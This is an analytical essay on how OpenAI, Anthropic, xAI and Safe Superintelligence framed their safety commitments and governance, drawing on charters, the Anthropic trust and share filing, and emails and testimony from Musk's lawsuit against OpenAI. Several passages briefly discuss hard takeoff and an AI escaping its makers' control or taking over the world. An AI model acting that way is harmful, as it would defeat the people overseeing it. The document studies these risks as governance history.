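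OpenAI's founders announced that they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Backers had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. People who thought AGI was a few years off and would take enormous amounts of compute would have planned to spend more. The announcement is consistent with a belief that AGI was possible and dangerous, but with no strong view on when it would arrive.

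OpenAI has since changed the text of its launch announcement. Its website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release with the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the day after the launch. "Safely" was the only limit that the founders put on distribution. Copies made by others at the time are therefore better evidence of what a lab promised than its current website.

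### The 2018 Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter a little over two years later. In it, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. The Charter then sets out four groups of commitments.

In the "broadly distributed benefits" section of its charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Courts normally enforce it on behalf of identifiable people, so it is hard to see who could sue for humanity. OpenAI also expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. None of these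 commitments depends on when AGI arrives. The need for money became pressing, and a year later OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company to raise billions of dollars.

The long-term safety section of OpenAI's charter commits the company to doing safety research and promoting its adoption across the field. OpenAI also commits there to stop competing with another project and assist it, a promise that is useful only if AGI is close.

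In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This justification for building AGI instead of just warning about it depends on how soon AGI is expected. A lead in 2018 would have done little to help a company shape a technology that arrived in 2090. But someone who expects AGI within a decade or two can argue that only the leading labs will have any say in it, an argument that also gives a company a permanent reason to go faster.

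In the charter's last part, on cooperation, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while making it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards. Researchers who plan to publish less for safety's sake must expect their own results to become dangerous within the period they are planning for. But secrecy also protects a company from rivals, and the clause provides no way to tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold research. One partial check would be whether OpenAI published more safety research as it published less about its models.

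### Testing the promise to stop competing

The stop-and-assist clause is unusual because a company promises in it to give up its main activity. It has several conditions, and in late 2026 they stood roughly as follows:

- *Another project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".* Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it and gave it a legal purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Charter contains no test for either quality, so OpenAI would have to judge its own rival.
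- *That project must be close to building AGI.* By their leaders' own forecasts, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind are.
- *It must be on course to get there before OpenAI does.* This is doubtful. Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither of those two had a lasting lead over the other.
- *A typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".* Counting from December 2026, that means by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 easily passes. Hassabis's range of two to three years straddles the line. Shane Legg's 50% by 2028 falls just short, because it is exactly even, and he was forecasting minimal AGI from anybody, not from one particular company.
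- *The companies must work out the details "in case-by-case agreements".* OpenAI has announced no such agreement, and regulators might object if one leading seller of AI agreed to stop competing with another.

At least one serious forecaster at a rival lab thinks the timing condition has been met. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement. Its executives have a strong incentive to find that those conditions don't all hold, because finding that they do would end much of the company's business.

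The trigger is also least likely to apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it feared. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of three labs builds AGI within two years, and that their chances of being first are 30%, 25% and 25%. If "success" means getting there first, no lab has a better-than-even chance, so the promise never takes effect even though AGI is probably imminent. If it means getting there at all, every lab might have a 60% chance, and it is unclear who should stop for whom. The clause works best when one project is far ahead, for instance at 60% against 10% for each of the others.

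Stopping might not be good for the world either, because handing OpenAI's researchers and compute to a single rival would remove a competitor and could concentrate power in a way that another part of the Charter forbids. People who fear a monopoly on AGI may therefore be glad that the clause is so hard to trigger, though those who fear a rushed launch above all will still want it used.

The promise still has some value because it is more specific than a general statement about valuing cooperation. Employees, journalists and regulators can ask OpenAI whether a given rival qualifies and, if not, why not.

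### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention the Charter or say whether the principles replace it. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the principles shape how it builds AI, which suggests that *Our principles* is now the working document.

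| Subject | 2015 announcement | 2018 Charter | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | hard to predict | uncertain, but with a two-year trigger | no estimate |
| Publishing research | strongly encouraged | most research for now, less in future | no policy |
| Other projects | free collaboration | stop competing and assist, under conditions | expects periods of working with "other AGI efforts" on serious problems |
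| Money | $1 billion pledged, little of it to spend soon | "substantial resources" | "huge amounts of compute" bought ahead of revenue |

Altman's new passage does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. He instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI could hardly break this expectation, because he does not specify what would require a pause. But the passage allows for a halt even when OpenAI is ahead, which may be the more useful case, whereas the Charter's clause applied only if OpenAI was behind.

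Altman's principles also drop the Charter's fear of a race. His first concern is that a handful of companies might control superintelligence, and he proposes giving capable AI to as many people as possible. This position is closer to OpenAI's 2015 announcement than to the Charter, and it is also an argument for selling more of OpenAI's product. Altman attributes the company's compute purchases to its belief in universal prosperity, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the principles as also justifying business decisions.

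Altman's example for caution is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019. He now calls that worry misplaced but says it taught the company to release systems step by step and learn from their use. He wants to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence comes in. The adaptability principle allows OpenAI to change its other principles, and the company promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" they change.

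Between 2018 and 2026, most founders came to expect AGI within a few years, and OpenAI dropped the only commitment in its statement of principles written for that situation. This is some evidence for the race and self-interest readings, since the promise disappeared when keeping it might have required OpenAI to give something up. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the clause assumed a single front-runner and no longer fitted a field of several labs. That reply would be stronger if OpenAI had replaced the clause with one suited to several labs, such as a shared condition for pausing.

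### Anthropic's argument from scaling to urgency

Anthropic's founders gave the clearest account of how belief in a short timeline could lead people to start a company. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins with the belief that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade.

In the mid-2010s some of the founders noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. The compute used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year, or doubling every 3.6 months, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years under the rule of thumb known as Moore's law. In 2019 several of the future founders helped work out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size and training data grow.

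In 2019, the possible obstacles to continued AI progress included logical reasoning, long-term memory, speed of learning and handling images as well as text. By 2023, Anthropic thought several of these obstacles, including reasoning, had been overcome. It added that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so there was plenty of room for spending to grow.

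That last point is weaker than it seems. If a large training run cost $100 million in 2023 and a giant scientific instrument costs around $10 billion, tenfold annual growth at constant prices would close that hundredfold gap in two years. The trend could continue for a decade only if chips and algorithms became much cheaper to use, or if investors spent far more than governments spend on telescopes. Investors have since done so, but nobody could have predicted that from the scaling laws in 2023.

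Anthropic argued that rapid AI progress could be dangerous because nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably. People might not notice when such a system went wrong, just as a chess novice might not spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Fast progress could also set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust. Anthropic therefore considered safety research urgent.

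The next step is the most open to dispute. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods don't work at all on small models. It also expected that if large models were dangerous, only they could provide convincing evidence of it. Legg had made a similar point in 2011, saying that safety analysis would be shaky without something concrete to study. But researchers could get access to advanced models from companies that already have them, without adding another competitor. Anthropic's founders could reply that a company can refuse access at any time, and that outsiders can't build safety methods into a product.

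This part of the argument also depends on AGI being near. If systems close to human level were 50 years away, a researcher could work on models a few years behind the best and lose little. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology, and said it would have preferred the transition to take centuries. It also conceded that its work on AI might have biased it towards expecting fast progress.

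Anthropic planned for three possibilities: that making advanced AI safe would turn out to be easy, hard but feasible, or essentially impossible. If it was essentially impossible, the company would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". If the situation was slightly less bleak, it might help to halt AI progress while research caught up. It did not say what evidence would lead it to either conclusion. OpenAI's Charter was more specific about its promise to assist a rival project that came close to building AGI first, giving "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a possible trigger.

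By 2026 the promise to act looked more conditional. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's share-offering filing to mean that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. By his account, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI came to improve AI. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in such filings, so they have reason to write them carefully. Mowshowitz found that the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that it did include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

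### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also tried to build their concern into the company's ownership. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit to people who took no part in a deal. The company thought AI might have larger externalities than any earlier product, and that ordinary company law pushes directors to put stockholders first. It did not want outsiders to interfere in daily business and intended the trust for "extreme events", such as a choice between checking a new model for catastrophic risks and getting it to market first.

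Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic hold a special class of its shares, Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would first choose one director of five, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Anthropic promised to reach that point within four years. This schedule was risky because, by Amodei's forecast, the AI he expected might arrive before the trustees had their majority. They got it in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

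At first, investors could overrule the trustees through "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, sees these provisions as a strength. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he told Gioino (2026) that trustees who can lose their posts will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

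The 2026 share offering moved much of this power to the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The trust still elects a majority of the board, and the founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. Public shareholders therefore choose none of the directors unless the founders are deadlocked, in which case the founders' share is voted in line with the public vote.

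The founders control 50.1% of the vote but own only about a tenth of the company, based on figures in Lichtenberg. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, or 1.68 billion between them. The company has roughly 17 billion shares in all, since another block of 846.8 million is about 5% of it. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's power has no expiry date.

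The trustees cannot manage the company or set its strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. If that is right, the offering largely resolves the old worry that investors would abolish the trust, but leaves the trust dependent on people inside the company it is supposed to check. That may work well while the founders still believe what they wrote in 2023, but it offers less protection if they change their minds.

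The trustees have changed as well. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained from that group in October 2026. He served with a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Without an AI safety specialist, the trustees will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when an emergency has begun, though good general judgement may be what they need to handle it.

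### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. The goal had no date or promise about rivals, but Musk argued at the time that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity in it. Although he expected AGI sooner than almost any other founder, his founding statement was among the least specific on safety. Expecting AGI soon therefore does not by itself lead a founder to write binding rules.

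Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders were much more explicit in June 2024. They announced that superintelligence was within reach and would be Safe Superintelligence's only goal and only product. They intended to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, free from short-term commercial pressure. Investors can accept a plan to sell nothing until superintelligence exists only if they don't expect to wait many decades, so the company depends on a fairly short timeline. The founders did not explain how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead. Gioino reports that Sutskever chose not to have a body like Anthropic's trust, with the power to overrule investors.

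### Who could enforce these promises

DeepMind's agreement was a contract between a company and its buyer. Such contracts are hard to enforce because the new owner can replace the managers who would have to complain.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit. But the public has few rights under this form. Anthropic explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Someone harmed by an AI system may sue over the harm, but not over the board's neglect of humanity's long-term benefit.

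OpenAI has stronger outside supervision. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation that appoints every director. Gioino reports that a safety committee of the foundation can veto safety-related decisions, and that state attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security. This is why Fried is not very concerned that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. He worries more that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, that Altman selected that board, and that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms. If those terms don't include the promise to stop competing, no official has clear grounds to hold OpenAI to it. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

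Fried doubts that guardians of this kind work at all. He and Idan Reiter compare the AI labs to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. A year later Unilever gave that partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Altman returned, and the directors who had worried about safety left, as did leading researchers.

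Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody knows how those directors would have fared if they had not acted. But the episode is the only time a board at one of these labs has used its full powers against a founder. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which forced the board to give way even though employees had no vote under the Charter.

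## OpenAI's private emails and sworn testimony

OpenAI's founders were blunter with one another than in their public Charter. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made many of the founders' private messages public. The court record and two OpenAI blog posts contain emails from 2015 to 2018, and a three-week trial in Oakland, California, added sworn testimony in spring 2026.

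Musk received most of these emails, and the other founders wanted his money, so some of them are sales pitches. The emails still show which arguments the founders expected to persuade each other.

### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would get start-up-style pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation", and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* traces OpenAI's beginnings to that reply.

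Altman gave no date for AGI in this email and did not mention the risk of losing control of it. The only danger he hinted at was that Google might build it first. His argument therefore relied more on the belief that nobody could prevent AGI than on a short timeline.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, and safety should be "a first-class requirement", an engineering phrase for something designed in from the start. He did not say what should happen if being first conflicted with being safe. He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should decide what counted as using AGI "for the good of the world" when that wasn't obvious. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some conflicts of interest.

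Altman also planned a public letter about regulation. He advised releasing it only after the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The delay may have been good tactics, but it put starting a new competitor ahead of calling for rules binding the whole industry.

In November the safety requirement became a proposed rule. Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this requirement. On paper, this gave the board a veto, but Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would hold three of the five seats and choose the two outsiders, so the founders would be judging their own work. The rule also covered only release, while someone who feared that an AI might escape control during development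 would want the board to approve its training as well.

Musk's reply dealt with the lab's independence from Y Combinator and the incentives created by Y Combinator stock, but did not mention the safety rule. The released emails don't make clear whether the rule reached the final bylaws. OpenAI (2024) reprinted the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start.

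Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Because Musk chose the $1 billion figure partly for how it would sound, it is poor evidence of what the founders thought AGI would cost.

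### Hard takeoff and the plan to become less open

Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning, 2 January 2016.

Sutskever thought the worry was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. He reasoned that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He thought the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing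 everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

This is good evidence for the caution reading. Sutskever's belief about how AGI might arrive led him to favor restricting his own company at a time when openness was popular. But the restriction would start later, and until then OpenAI would benefit in recruiting from a policy its founders expected to drop. The launch announcement had encouraged publishing without mentioning this plan.

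In the body of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted a part of the email that supported its legal position that Musk had agreed to less openness. It left out the preceding passage on hard takeoff, which gave a safety reason for secrecy, and the remark about recruitment that followed, which gave a less flattering reason for delaying secrecy.

In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. Sutskever replied that researchers could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. A few days later, in a discussion of salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He blamed what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

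These messages are hard to explain as marketing, because Musk was the donor and was arguing for spending more. He seems to have believed that a rival might build AGI within a few years, and he responded by asking for higher pay offers, quick results and "a high sense of urgency". He did not ask for more safety research in either message. For Musk in 2016, the race reading fits much better than the self-interest reading.

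### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

By the summer of 2017, the founders thought they needed far more money for compute, and Sutskever had told Musk that AGI might be possible within several years. In July, Brockman outlined a path in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and later turn into a "government project", with question marks in place of a date for that last step.

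The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would run the for-profit company. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He imagined a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about 25% of the influence. In the commentary to its December 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Musk's words about initial control but left out that this would change quickly, although it reprinted the whole email below.

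On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. The two had been close to accepting Musk's terms, but now told him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk had told them that being able to leave would protect them, but they disagreed because the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to AGI.

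Two of Altman's co-founders also told him they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They couldn't tell whether his talk of AGI was sincere, so outsiders may also find it hard to judge a founder's sincerity.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves for not seriously considering what success would mean "because it seemed so hubristic", and for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

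That comparison sums up the caution reading. But Sutskever and Brockman were working on AGI full time and still nearly gave up control of it without discussion. By their own account, money distracted them from a belief they already professed. A founder's belief in AGI may therefore do little for safety unless something reminds the founder of it when making a decision.

The main danger discussed in these emails is that the wrong person might control AGI. A different danger is that nobody would control it. Getting to AGI first protects the world if a rival would misuse it, but hurrying makes things worse if any lab's AGI might escape its makers' control.

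Musk replied to the "Honest Thoughts" email nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and the plan for a for-profit company lapsed.

The fear of losing control of AGI is much clearer in an email Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018. He wanted more work on safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noted at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also thought OpenAI should make it known that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI published its Charter about ten weeks later, so the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI had at least one sincere-sounding private precedent.

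Brockman made these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". In the same email, he reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite for investments". A short timeline and a concern for safety were already helping OpenAI raise money and build its reputation, even if Brockman was sincere. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, but it had not done so by 2021. An optimistic forecast for safety makes a short timeline for AGI seem less frightening and can make moving fast easier to justify.

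Two messages from 2018 suggest that OpenAI's staff took the dangers seriously. In January, Altman told Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about a plan to raise money through a cryptocurrency, and that he wanted to give the whole staff a chance to weigh in early. The founders dropped the plan, though Musk's stated objection was that it would damage OpenAI's credibility. In April, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, passed on news from Altman that OpenAI's software was improving so quickly at Dota 2, a team video game, that some staff worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This account is third-hand, but it is a rare record of people inside a lab starting to expect AGI sooner.

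### The staff meeting of February 2018

Musk left OpenAI's board that February and explained his reasons at a company-wide meeting. OpenAI dates the meeting to 20 February, but KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's courtroom notes, put it on the 18th, a Sunday.

Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern five months earlier and is now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that nearly all of the 50 or 60 employees attended. By his account, reported by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk said that Tesla would speed up its AI work and might compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race.

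Achiam then told Musk that racing to AGI was unsafe. He told the jury that nobody at OpenAI knew which technical path would lead to AGI, or whether it was science fiction to think that a system left running overnight could become "so unbelievably smart" that it could take over the world. Musk's plan therefore seemed to him "obviously unsafe and reckless". He testified that Musk became defensive and called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Achiam a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

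Brockman testified that Musk went further and saw no hope for OpenAI, would not work on safety, and thought catching up was the most important thing. According to Brockman, Musk said there was no purpose "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". On this view, a lab that is behind wastes its effort on safety because the winner will ignore it. The Charter's case for staying at the cutting edge is a milder version of this argument.

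Musk remembered the exchange with Achiam differently. According to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, he testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", but denied calling anyone a jackass. The trophy would support Achiam's account of a clash over safety, though not every detail of it. OpenAI's lawyers decided not to show the trophy to the jury, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told WIRED (*OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court*) that it was irrelevant and prejudicial.

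Brockman's testimony also differs in tone from OpenAI's March 2024 post, which he signed. In the post, OpenAI wrote that Musk told the team he supported their effort to find their own way to raise billions. Musk could also have told them their chances were hopeless, but OpenAI emphasised whichever statement was more useful at the time.

If Achiam is broadly right, Musk and the safety staff all thought AGI might arrive suddenly or soon, but this led Musk to want to go faster and the safety staff to want more care. Achiam's colleagues gave him a trophy for objecting, which is a good sign for OpenAI's early safety culture. But it was easier to applaud him for standing up to a director who was leaving to compete with them than it would have been if he had challenged Altman.

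### From "AGI is coming" to "we must build it first"

The founders never set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from the emails and the testimony, it has six premises, each open to an objection:

1. *AGI is coming, perhaps soon.* Musk's odds for DeepMind and Brockman's ten years were guesses, and Musk's window closed in early 2019 without AGI. Even low odds can justify preparing, but a founder who expected AGI much later could wait to see who else was building it and how.
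2. *Nobody can stop it.* Altman gave no reason for this in May 2015. Even if a permanent halt is impossible, governments could slow AGI down or license the companies building it, and Altman promised in the same email to support regulation. Everyone who treats the claim as a reason to build also helps to make it true.
3. *Whoever builds it first will have decisive power.* This is plausible after a hard takeoff. If AI improves gradually, a lab that is a few months behind can catch up, and being second is not a disaster. Achiam's testimony suggests that OpenAI's staff did not know which to expect.
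4. *The likely winner would use it badly.* The released emails contain a lot of suspicion of Google and DeepMind, but no comparison of their safety work with OpenAI's plans. DeepMind's founders had by then bargained with Google for an ethics board to control any AGI they made, which is odd behaviour for aspiring dictators.
5. *We would use it better.* Less than two years after the launch, Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk might become a dictator and doubted Altman's motives. The people with the best view of OpenAI's leaders were not sure they could trust them with AGI.
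6. *Entering the race would not make it much more dangerous.* Achiam and the safety staff disputed this when Musk proposed to enter it again through Tesla. It applied equally to OpenAI, which had begun by competing with DeepMind for researchers and raising its own pay to keep them.

Much depends on the last premise. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the current leader builds AGI and 10% if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 30% chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if competition makes both labs hurry, and this adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the world would have been safer without the newcomer. In general, entering helps only if haste adds less risk than the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage.

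These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out some benefits, such as safety research that a newcomer publishes and its rivals use. It still exposes a problem for OpenAI's early years. In January 2018, Musk wrote that the company was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". If he was right, OpenAI had almost no chance of making AGI safer by building it first, but could still make Google hurry. Musk took his pessimism as a reason to start another competitor.

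Anyone who distrusts the leading company can also make this argument. Altman and Musk used it against Google in 2015, and Musk used it again when he left OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's staff have justified their work in much the same way. Each founder may be sincere and even safer than the last, but every new entrant has a smaller chance of winning and adds to the pressure on the others.

### The verdict

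On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. His two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The law sets time limits of two and three years for such claims (The Ringer, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the case. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that an appeal would be difficult. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

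The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

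The trial did not test the founders' beliefs about AGI either. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that when Musk repeated his fear that AI could kill everyone, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that catastrophe and extinction were outside the scope of the case. She also said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed. But they decided the case on timing, so the verdict does not show whom they believed about the promises made in OpenAI's early years.

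### The choice of exhibits and the witnesses' stakes

Lawyers on both sides chose exhibits to win the case. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team used private messages to make Musk look power-hungry, while Musk's team tried to show that Altman and Brockman wanted to get rich.

Brockman's private journal for six weeks of August and September 2017 came to about a hundred typed pages, Piedmont Exedra reports, and Musk's lawyers relied on selected lines. In one, Brockman considered how a change of structure might bring him $1 billion. He testified that the journal was a stream of thought that contained contradictions. The line shows that he thought about money, which he and Sutskever had already admitted in "Honest Thoughts". A reader would need the full hundred pages to judge whether he thought about money more than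 AGI.

The subject of the lawsuit also shaped what became public. The case was about promises to a donor and the structure of a charity, so the lawyers had little reason to produce emails about safety experiments. Their scarcity in the record is therefore weak evidence that the founders neglected safety. No comparable set of founders' emails has come out of DeepMind or Anthropic, so OpenAI may look more quarrelsome and interested in money than its rivals partly because it had to hand over its messages.

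Nearly all the main witnesses had a lot to gain or lose. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. KTVU reported that Achiam's was worth more than $50 million, while Piedmont Exedra reported only that he agreed it was worth more than $10 million. Lopatto reported that Achiam had also sold more than $10 million of shares. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists his stakes in Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, which do business with OpenAI. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion. He said he wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charity.

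The witnesses' statements deserve the most weight when they hurt the person making them. Musk agreed under cross-examination that any for-profit AI company, including xAI, creates a safety risk, and he gained nothing by saying so. His statement therefore deserves more weight than Brockman and Achiam's descriptions of him as reckless about safety, which helped their own company.

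## Spending on computing power

The 2017 talks about a for-profit OpenAI began because its researchers had come to think that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of hardware, far more than donors were giving. The talks broke down over who would control the company.

In an email that OpenAI has released, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk on 12 June 2017 that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster of computers let a lab run more experiments at once but did not make any one of them faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learnt to make hundreds of processors work on one experiment, and Sutskever thought the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times. He wanted OpenAI to have ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, within two months. Musk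 agreed the next morning and asked for the cheapest way to keep a shortage of computing power from holding OpenAI back.

### "The business of building AGI"

Sutskever made the longer case in an email of 12 July, which OpenAI published. He thought that neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware. People usually decide that a problem is hard because clever people have failed at it for a long time, and he thought this was misleading for AI.

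Sutskever observed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible at any time. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

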